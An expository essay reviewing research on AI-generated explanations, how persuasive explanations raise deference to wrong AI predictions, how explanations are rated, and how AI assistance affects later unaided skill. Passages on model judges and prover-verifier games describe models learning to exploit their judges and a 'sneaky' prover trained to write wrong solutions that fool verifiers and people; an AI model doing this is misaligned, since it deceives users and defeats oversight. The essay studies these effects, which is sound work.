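Someone who can't tell whether the details in an explanation are right has to judge it by how it sounds. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In the study, 623 people with no medical background looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each one showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the prediction of an AI system, which was right about ten of them.

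Some people saw only the prediction and the system's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the system, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help from the AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
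|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

There were only two possible diagnoses, so anyone who rejected a wrong prediction got the right answer. The table therefore shows that written explanations raised people's agreement with right predictions by 13.4 points and with wrong ones by 21.1. The kinds of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong, as would be expected if they mainly made people more willing to follow the AI.

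GPT-4V explained whatever the other system had predicted. When that system mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole using the signs doctors use to recognise melanoma, including that one half didn't match the other. The description was partly accurate. A lay reader could see the uneven shape in the photograph but wouldn't know that some harmless moles also look like this. A detail that readers can confirm may therefore mislead them if they don't know how strong the evidence is.

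Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the condition in each photograph rather than choose between two. Zewe (2026) reports in an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that wrong AI advice didn't mislead clinicians and that they did best with a prediction and no explanation. The evidence for both claims is weak. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly have made them less accurate. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

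A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more informative, though it has a similar flaw. Xu and colleagues classed people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found that a larger share of students than physicians were deferential. But a student who ignored the AI and didn't know the diagnosis would also count as deferential. Better evidence suggests that written explanations helped the physicians judge their own answers. Without AI, their confidence was barely related to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08), but the correlation was 0.49 when they had written explanations.

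Specialists can get a modest benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when it came with an explanation. Individual results varied a lot, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same.

Knowledge of the particular question matters as well as general training. When Palod and colleagues' participants said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time without any explanation. When they said they couldn't solve it, they judged correctly 46.7% of the time without an explanation and between 51.2% and 58.9% of the time with one, depending on the type of explanation. Some of these groups were very small, but it makes sense that people who already know the answer don't need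 an explanation to recognise it. Explanations are more useful to people who don't know the answer but can follow the steps to it.

### How often the model is right

Whether greater willingness to accept answers does any harm depends on how many of them are wrong. If a is the share of the model's answers that are right, then

share judged correctly = aH + (1 − a)(1 − F)

When nearly all answers are right, the first term dominates, so a persuasive explanation raises the total even if it adds nothing to discrimination. The laypeople in the skin study illustrate this. Averaged over all 12 photographs, their accuracy rose by 7.7 points with written explanations and by 4.8 points with predictions alone. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average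 accuracy as long as

4.8a > 6.5(1 − a)

or, in other words, as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. It was right 83% of the time.

An average gives every mistake the same weight, even though someone who mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole may die, while the reverse may lead to an unnecessary appointment. Most of the improvement that AI help brought to laypeople was in recognising harmless moles.

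In the experiments by Palod and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, half of the AI's answers were wrong. This is a sensible way to study whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, because it gives researchers enough wrong answers to analyze. But it exaggerates the harm that persuasive explanations would do with a more accurate model.

People can also make mistakes by being too sceptical of an accurate model. The counts from the CORA study imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the cases that physicians considered, while physicians using their own judgement were right in 82.6%. They would have done better by accepting every answer, though they couldn't have known this in advance. In 61 cases, a physician started with a wrong answer, saw CORA's right one and still ended up wrong, compared with only 17 cases in which a physician gave up a right answer when CORA's was wrong. Some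 of those 17 mistakes might be more dangerous than the 61, but a design that only discouraged physicians from trusting CORA would probably have made them less accurate overall.

When a model is highly accurate, its remaining mistakes are also harder to find. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, to readers who can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as Palod and colleagues' participants did with arguments for and against. These readers would reject 27 of the wrong answers, but also 307 of the 950 right ones. Only 8% of the answers they rejected would be wrong, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones. Readers who did as well as Lim and colleagues' participants did with plain step-by-step reasoning would reject 48 wrong answers and 73 right ones, so about 40% of the answers they rejected would be wrong. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from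 a model with such a good record, so they would reject fewer right answers but also miss more of the 50 mistakes.

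## Feeling that one understands, and how explanations are rated

Many studies of explanations only ask readers whether they understood, which is much easier than running the experiment needed to find out whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

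In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this with everyday things like zippers and can openers. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. People learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
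4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation.
6. They rated their understanding again.

Ratings fell by about half a standard deviation in two of the experiments. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth and found it was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People who try to recall the capital of Peru find out at once whether they know it. But people who can picture a zipper's slider and know what it's for may mistake this for knowing how it locks the teeth together. Education doesn't remove the illusion. In a study cited by Gaviria and Corredor, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, though not everyday ones.

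In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate how well they understood six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for all six, including the five they hadn't explained. People even reported knowing less about how snow forms after trying to explain a zipper. Trying to explain something seems to make people more modest in general, which is useful, but a lower rating doesn't show exactly what they have failed to understand.

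These experiments tested knowledge people thought they already had, but people can make the same mistake after receiving a new explanation. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners tend to assume that if they understand what they can observe, they also understand the mechanism behind it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could strengthen the illusion, because people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up.

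### Explanations of a lending system

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to explanations about a model. Participants imagined that they were private lenders on a website where an AI system predicted each borrower's risk of missing a payment. A table listed 16 loan requests, with facts that raised the predicted risk shaded red and those that lowered it shaded blue. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

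Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew which facts mattered more than others.

| When people gave the rating | On a video call | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
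| After writing down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the system's output in eight cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the online group got only 2.66 of the eight predictions right and the video group got 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. But the online group's ratings hardly changed until people saw their scores, and then fell below where they had been before the explanations. By then, people had also seen the right answers with explanations, so they probably understood the system better than at any earlier point. Some of the drop may just reflect disappointment with the score.

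Writing down how the system works clearly lowered ratings only in the video group, which spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with 7 for the online group. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people willing to put in the effort. The two groups were also recruited from different sources (a university mailing list and a paid survey site), so effort may not be the only reason for the difference.

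The shading described the prediction for each borrower, and people made mistakes when they applied it to other borrowers. How much one fact mattered depended on the others, so having three dependents could lower one borrower's risk and barely change another's. Explanations in ordinary language can mislead people too. They made Hong and Roth's volunteers much more confident about predicting GPT-4 but hardly more accurate.

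### Four ways to score an explanation

Researchers and developers mostly score explanations in one of four ways. The last column uses the disease test to show how each score could mislead.

| Method | What it measures | How the score can be high when understanding is low |
|---|---|---|
| Readers rate their satisfaction or understanding | How clear the explanation felt | A patient follows every line of the count but can't redo it with new figures |
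| Readers choose between explanations | Which one they like more or find more convincing | The longer, more confident version wins, though neither shows where the 89 false positives come from |
| Another model scores the text against a rubric | Whether the text has the listed qualities | The judge can follow Bayes's rule, but the patient can't |
| Readers take a comprehension test | What they can answer after reading | The questions only ask for figures the patient has just read |

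Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, used the first method. They showed 128 people seven charts about how AI systems had made predictions, such as a heat map of a circuit board that a system had rejected as faulty. People saw each chart with and without a written explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a scale from 1 to 5, the explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points (from 3.61 to 3.96) and trust in the prediction by 0.26 points. Nearly all of the rise in trust was statistically linked to the rise in perceived understanding.

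Nobody took a test, and Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have created only an illusion of understanding. Two details make this a serious possibility. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, a difference that could be due to chance, so they may not have read it closely. The researchers had also told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any improvements in accuracy, so its text about the circuit board reported that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the heat map, but it doesn't explain how the model works. Perceived understanding rose more for this chart than for any other, by 0.53 points. However, the text also explained what the colours meant, so some of that rise probably reflected real understanding.

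People may also prefer explanations that don't improve their decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Martens and colleagues in which readers found stories written by a language model more convincing than the technical explanations behind them in at least 90% of cases. Marusich and colleagues tested whether such text improves decisions. Their 320 participants judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. All saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy didn't change significantly.

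### Length and empty reasons

Readers also find an answer more believable when it comes with more text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old models now. Some answers had long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others had short ones of 24 to 34 words. The rest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

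People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long, at about a hundred words. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by calculating how often a person would give a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no real difference by about four to one.

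Both scores may be low partly because the researchers varied the wording independently of whether the answer was right, so "I am sure" didn't make an answer more likely to be correct. When they looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a few words of accurate doubt were more useful to them than a longer argument.

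In the extreme case, an explanation contains no information. Eiband and colleagues have studied such "placebic" explanations, which *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, describes as artificial and without useful content. An example would be "the chance is about 9% because that is the probability of having the disease after a positive result", where the words after "because" restate the answer instead of giving a reason for it.

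One of the short explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment gave a false reason for a correct answer. The question was about a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that both carts then have the same velocity, but gave as its reason that velocity is "conserved in collisions". In fact, the moving cart slows to three quarters of its original speed, and the two carts have the same velocity because they are stuck together. A reader who knows no physics couldn't tell that GPT-3.5's reason is wrong, and might feel that they had learned something.

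### Models as judges

Reading thousands of explanations takes a long time, so developers often have another model score them against a list of criteria. Marusich and colleagues describe one system in which the model scores accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. These are qualities of the text that don't depend on who is reading, so Bayes's rule with the right figures filled in would do well on all four, even though many patients couldn't use it.

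Model judges may also rate explanations wrongly. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that superficial cues can sway them, and that a model in training can learn to exploit the judge that scores it.

A more capable judge wouldn't necessarily solve this. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that several studies of legibility, or how easily a reader can follow and check a text, use a strong AI model in place of a human reader. Such a judge may fill in missing steps itself and find a text clear when the intended reader wouldn't. For many purposes, a judge that knows about as much as the intended reader would be better.

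### What training on ratings rewards

Scores matter more when developers train a model to increase them. To train an assistant on raters' preferences, they often use a second model, the reward model, which learns to give each reply a score r so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the assistant to write replies with higher scores.

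The formula doesn't include why raters prefer a reply or what they can do after reading it. If replacing Bayes's rule with the count of 1,000 people added a point to the score, and adding a confident paragraph did too, training would reward both changes equally. But the count helps only with certain problems, while a confident paragraph can be added to almost any answer, so a model might well learn to add such paragraphs more readily than to use counts. It is hard to say how much this has affected current assistants, because developers also train them in other ways and can penalise padding.

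Raters who knew the subject well would give fewer points to an empty paragraph. But because they already understand the answer, they can't easily tell whether an explanation would help someone who doesn't.

### Training for text that a weaker model can check

Developers can instead reward text that a weaker reader is able to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training a model only to get the right answers to school maths problems can make its written solutions less legible. They therefore trained models in three roles, over repeated rounds:

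- A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
- A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept.
- A "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept.

The sneaky prover gave the verifier practice at catching persuasive mistakes. During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, though nobody had trained the prover on human ratings. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Text that fools a small model can evidently fool people too, so the method is useful only if developers make sure users get the helpful prover.

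The method also produced a model that was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid this "legibility tax" by first training a solver purely for accuracy, then training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker model can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong, so a good translation of a wrong solution should make the mistake easier to find. Kim and Lee leave tests with human readers to future work.

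This kind of training needs problems with known answers to teach the verifier which solutions are correct, so it would be hard to apply to career advice. It also rewards text that readers can check, which may not help them understand, as with the line-by-line proof about odd numbers.

### What ratings can still show

A defender of ratings could reply that clarity is worth measuring for its own sake. People learn nothing from an explanation they give up on after two lines, however accurate it is. A low rating is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, at least for readers like those who gave it. Ratings are also cheap enough to collect for thousands of explanations, which is rarely possible with tests.

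Some evidence supports this reply. Xuan and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of simple prediction models and tested whether they understood the explanations. Those who did were more confident than those who didn't, so confidence was some indication of understanding. In Martens and colleagues' study, the stories that readers found so convincing also greatly improved their scores on questions about how the model reasoned, at least compared with raw tables of each factor's contribution.

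Ratings are most useful for rejecting explanations that people can't or won't read. They are less useful for choosing between two explanations that seem clear, since participants in Lim and colleagues' study missed many mistakes in the format they liked best. A developer could use ratings to discard the unreadable versions and then test readers on the rest.

### What a comprehension test needs

A test that asks readers to repeat the explanation mostly measures memory. A test of understanding has to include cases that the explanation didn't cover. Chromik and colleagues, for example, asked people to predict the system's output for new borrowers.

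Xuan and colleagues' study shows why new cases aren't enough. For each explanation, people judged one statement about something it contained and another about something it left open. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been £5,000 higher. The applicant can't tell from this whether income was the most important factor in the decision, but could easily assume it was.

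People found it harder to recognise what an explanation left open than what it contained. The kinds of explanation they understood best, such as charts of how much each factor mattered, were also those they most often read too much into. People who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

A test for someone who has just read the count of 1,000 people could therefore include questions like these.

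| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Is someone who tests positive more likely to be healthy than ill? | Yes |
| A better test still detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags only 1% of healthy people. What is the chance of illness after a positive result? | Just under half |
| A program flags 90% of copied essays and 9% of honest ones, and 20% of essays are copied. What share of flagged essays are copied? | About 71% |
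| Is 9% the right figure for a patient who already has symptoms? | The explanation doesn't settle this |
| If the same person tests positive twice, what is the chance that they are ill? | The explanation doesn't settle this |

The last question is hard because a reader who has learned the method can easily calculate an answer of about 50%, which would be right if the two results were independent. But if something in a healthy person's blood triggers the test every time, a second positive result adds little, and the chance could stay near 9%.

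The test needs a mix of questions, because otherwise people could do well by always answering that the explanation doesn't settle the matter. It also needs a comparison group who see only the answer, since some people could already solve these problems. The two kinds of question should have separate scores, because someone could get every calculation right and still tell a patient with obvious symptoms that their chance of being ill is only 9%.

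## What people can do after the assistant is taken away

Someone who answers such questions correctly has usually just read the explanation, but a doctor has to interpret a positive test months later, perhaps with no assistant to ask. Researchers therefore also measure unaided performance, which is how well a person can do a task after losing access to the assistant.

How well someone does a task with an assistant can differ a lot from how well they do it after the assistant is taken away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on an older distinction in psychology between performance, which is how well people do while they practise, and learning, which is the change that remains after a delay and under new conditions. Practice that feels hard often produces more lasting learning than easy practice, because people learn partly by recalling things and correcting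 their own mistakes. An assistant that removes the difficulty could therefore improve performance during practice but reduce learning.

### Help, thinking and ability

Fan separates three things that are easy to confuse when people discuss how AI affects learning. The disease test can illustrate them.

| What varies | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The help on offer | Z | The assistant gives the answer, 9%, or only asks how many healthy people would test positive |
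| The thinking the person does | A | The student works out 9% of 990, or copies the answer without reading the working |
| The change in ability | ΔK = K₁ − K₀ | The student couldn't solve the problem about copied essays before, but can a week later |

K₀ and K₁ are the student's unaided performance before and after using the assistant. Fan uses Y for the work the student hands in, which can be perfect even if ΔK, the change from K₀ to K₁, is zero.

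The help students get influences their thinking but doesn't determine it. A student who can get only hints may keep asking until the hints add up to the answer, while one given the full answer may cover it up and try the problem first. Researchers can randomly assign the help but not the thinking, because nobody can make a student think. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference in later scores very probably comes from the help.

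### Losses after practice with an assistant

In the best-known trial, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils maths problems to practise. Some pupils had plain GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, and some had no AI. All later took an exam without AI. Fan reports the results relative to those who practised without AI.

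| Help during practice | Practice score | Later exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Version that gave hints | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the exam loss with plain GPT-4 at 0.19 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A loss of this size would put an average pupil behind nearly 58% of those who had no AI. The effect was real but modest, at about five marks out of 100. The hints prevented the loss, but pupils who had them did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised alone, despite more than doubling their practice scores.

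In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers, 48 of whom had at least four years' experience. The developers had never used Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once, and had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Half the developers, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o assistant capable of writing the complete code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

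The developers with the assistant scored about 50% on average, and those without it about 67%. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%.) The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. They also reported learning more, so in this case people's own impressions were right on average.

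Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and grouped the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Pattern of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
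| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The scores vary widely, but the highest is the average of only two people. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as developers who had no assistant, so at best they avoided a loss.

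*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. GPT-5 was available in a sidebar and had already been given each problem and its solution, so anyone could get the answer by typing "answer?". After five to 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. They could skip any of them.

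| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI / no AI | Skipped, after AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates how much worse people do after the assistant is taken away. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker people stayed in the AI group. The second experiment based exclusions on a pretest without AI, and the gap between the groups was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first.

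Some of the loss also came from people being less willing to work on problems, rather than less able to solve them. In the second experiment, people who had used AI got about 79% of the problems they attempted right, and the others got about 83%. The people with AI had more likely missed some practice and got used to instant answers than forgotten how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick help changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort.

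The researchers don't know whether the effect lasts, because they tested people immediately. Fan cites one trial with a long delay, in which Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

### Gains after studying with an assistant

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. All of them could read an introductory text and search the web, and half could also use AI, mostly GPT-4o. Without AI, they all took a test immediately afterwards, and another test about a week later, when they also wrote a second essay.

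| Unaided result | Average without AI access | Gain from AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% | 7.2 points (0.28 SD) |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points (0.21 SD) |
| Essay a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.33 points (0.24 SD) |

About 30% of the students given a ChatGPT account never used it, so the gains were probably larger for those who did. The evidence for a lasting gain is weaker than for an immediate one, because differences as large as those a week later would arise by chance about 7% to 8% of the time. Students with AI access also cheated more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain. They found no cheating on the second test.

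In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found that people could learn from AI text with very little effort. In one experiment, 2,003 people had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some then rewrote a cover letter with an AI tool, others rewrote it alone, and a third group just looked at a version that AI had rewritten. Everyone then improved a new letter without AI.

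People who had only seen the example did 0.37 SD better than those who had practised alone, and as well as those who had practised with the tool. They had also spent about three minutes less on it. A day later, those who came back for another test were still 0.32 SD ahead of the people who had practised alone.

The scores may overstate the benefit of seeing an example, because GPT-4o marked the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool followed. People who saw the tool's work had in effect seen a model answer. Other people, who chose which of two letters was more likely to get an interview, preferred letters from the example group 52% of the time and letters from those who had practised alone 47% of the time. This advantage is smaller, but it suggests that seeing an example improved the letters as well as their scores.

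Practising alone was also a weak comparison, because in another of the experiments, people who had rewritten a letter alone did no better the next day than people who hadn't practised at all. Feedback from professional editors was a tougher comparison. People who practised with AI scored 0.20 SD higher on the marking scheme than those who had this feedback, but the two groups' letters were equally likely to win the imaginary interview.

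People can also learn maths from AI-written help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised maths problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% with no help.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that only some finished work shows how it was done. Readers can see the short sentences and clear headings in a good cover letter, but the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show the method. For this reason, Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would carry over to maths or programming. The count of 1,000 people is more like the cover letter because it shows steps that people can copy, while a bare "9%" is more like the answer to a fraction problem.

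The tests also measured different things. Contractor and Reyes mainly tested whether students knew and understood facts about a new topic, which they could learn by reading an assistant's explanations. Shen and Tamkin included questions on finding errors, and Liu and colleagues tested fractions. People get better at both by doing them, and the assistant could do that work for them.

The studies also gave people different reasons to learn. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee of $150 and told everyone to finish as fast as possible. Liu and colleagues told people that their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct test answers and good essays, and Lira and colleagues also rewarded good work on the final test. A person who wants only to finish has little reason to read an explanation. But rewards aren't always enough. Contractor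 and Reyes describe a trial in which Franco and colleagues paid 572 students according to their scores on an Esperanto exam, and students who had studied with ChatGPT did no better than those who had studied without it.

How people use the time they save may matter as much. Both groups at Middlebury spent about 33 minutes on the task, but students with AI access spent about 5% less of that time on writing and 4% more on reading and searching. They worked in a computer lab with few distractions, whereas a student who saves ten minutes at home may just stop ten minutes earlier. Contractor and Reyes cite evidence of this from Strömberg and colleagues, who found that the lower exam scores linked to AI among Chinese secondary pupils were mostly among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as those without it scored the same as them.

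These explanations are plausible, but none of these trials varied the task, the rewards and the time separately, so it's hard to say how much each one matters. The losses reported above also aren't typical. Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 trials, including Bastani and colleagues', and found that students who had used AI scored 0.19 SD higher than control groups when later tested without it, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. But they left out working professionals and people recruited from the general public online, so the average doesn't include Shen and Tamkin's or Liu and colleagues' experiments.

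There is less evidence about long-term use. *Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield) compares two sections of a semester-long economics course. Only one section was allowed to use AI, and its students were trained to use it. Exam scores didn't detectably differ, but with only 29 and 28 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK schools in which LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, drafted messages to pupils who had made mistakes in maths. It helped them correct their misconceptions as well as human tutors alone did. But the researchers chose the kind of tutoring separately for each session, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of months of AI tutoring.

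### Whether asking for explanations protects learning

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the losses were concentrated among people who mainly asked the AI for answers. This seems to support the conclusion many people draw from these trials, that AI is harmless or even helpful if you ask it for explanations instead. The pretest scores below are calculated from the changes that Liu and colleagues report.

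| How people said they used the assistant | People | Solved in pretest | Solved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 76% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 78% | 89% |
| No assistant available | 277 | 76% | 77% |

Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern when an assistant read the students' chats and sorted them by whether the AI had worked with the student or done the work for them. The gains are relative to students without AI access, who had scored 30.6% on a test before they started.

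| How students used the AI | Students | Score before starting | Gain on the same day | Gain a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor | 46 | 26.5% | 0.34 SD | 0.24 SD |
| Both as a tutor and to do the work | 20 | 37.0% | 0.58 SD | 0.28 SD |
| To do the work | 7 | 42.9% | 0.29 SD | −0.24 SD |

People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the subject or more willing to make an effort. They might have learned more no matter what the assistant gave them.

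In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who had the assistant but never used it solved 89% of the problems at the end, compared with 77% for the group who had no assistant. Both groups had done the same problems without help, so the assistant can't have caused the difference. The people who ignored it were probably more determined, or better at fractions than three easy pretest questions could show. Similar differences between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers could account for some of the gap between them.

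The developers who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code had the lowest quiz scores and took the longest. This habit may have kept them from learning, but they may also have asked for more fixes because they didn't understand the library and so made more errors.

Whether developers asked for an explanation also didn't neatly predict whether they learned. Of the 25 whose recordings Shen and Tamkin could watch, 21 asked for at least one explanation. Only four never did, so at least eight of the 12 people in the three low-scoring groups must have asked for one. How they used the explanation, and how much of the other work they gave to the AI, probably mattered more than whether they asked.

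The seven Middlebury students who let AI do the work had the highest scores before they started, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the objection, that weaker students do this. The seven may still have cared less about the topic, but they are too few to support much of a conclusion, and their loss a week later could easily be due to chance. When Claude Fable 5.1 sorted the same chats, it put 18 students in this group.

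### What the randomized comparisons establish

In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) gave some people GPT-4's explanations of practice problems and showed others only the correct answers. Those who got explanations did better when they later worked on problems without help. Even explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers led to more learning than correct answers alone, though less than correct explanations did. This makes sense if the method is sound, because a student could learn to solve the disease problem from a count of 1,000 people that ends with a mistake in the division.

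This is better evidence for explanations than the patterns of use are, because people didn't choose whether they got explanations or bare answers. But it compares only those two, so it doesn't show whether people would have learned more by working without AI.

According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), the people in this study who learned most had tried the problems before reading the explanations. But working alone first may not always be best. In a trial by Fischer and colleagues that Contractor and Reyes describe, students read two passages from an economics textbook. Those who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher on an exam than those with only the textbook. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored only 0.13 SD higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that could be due to chance.

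Contractor and Reyes also identify six trials that gave people the same AI tool but steered some of them towards learning from it. The trials are by Bastani and colleagues, Gallegos, and teams led by Hou, Kreijkes, Bassner and Franco.

| Trial | What the researchers added | Effect on later unaided scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani | Hints instead of answers | 0.18 SD higher |
| Gallegos | Written guidance | 0.22 SD higher |
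| Hou | A structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 SD higher |
| Kreijkes | A requirement to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher |
| Bassner | A tutor with built-in guidance | No detectable difference |
| Franco | Written guidance | No improvement |

Steering therefore seems to help overall, but three of the four gains are small, and the largest comes from a trial with only 95 students across three groups. In Shen and Tamkin's study, by comparison, the top three groups scored about 37 points higher than the bottom three, a difference of more than 1.5 SD. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and not everyone follows guidance, but someone who usually asks for answers probably wouldn't gain 37 points by asking for explanations instead.

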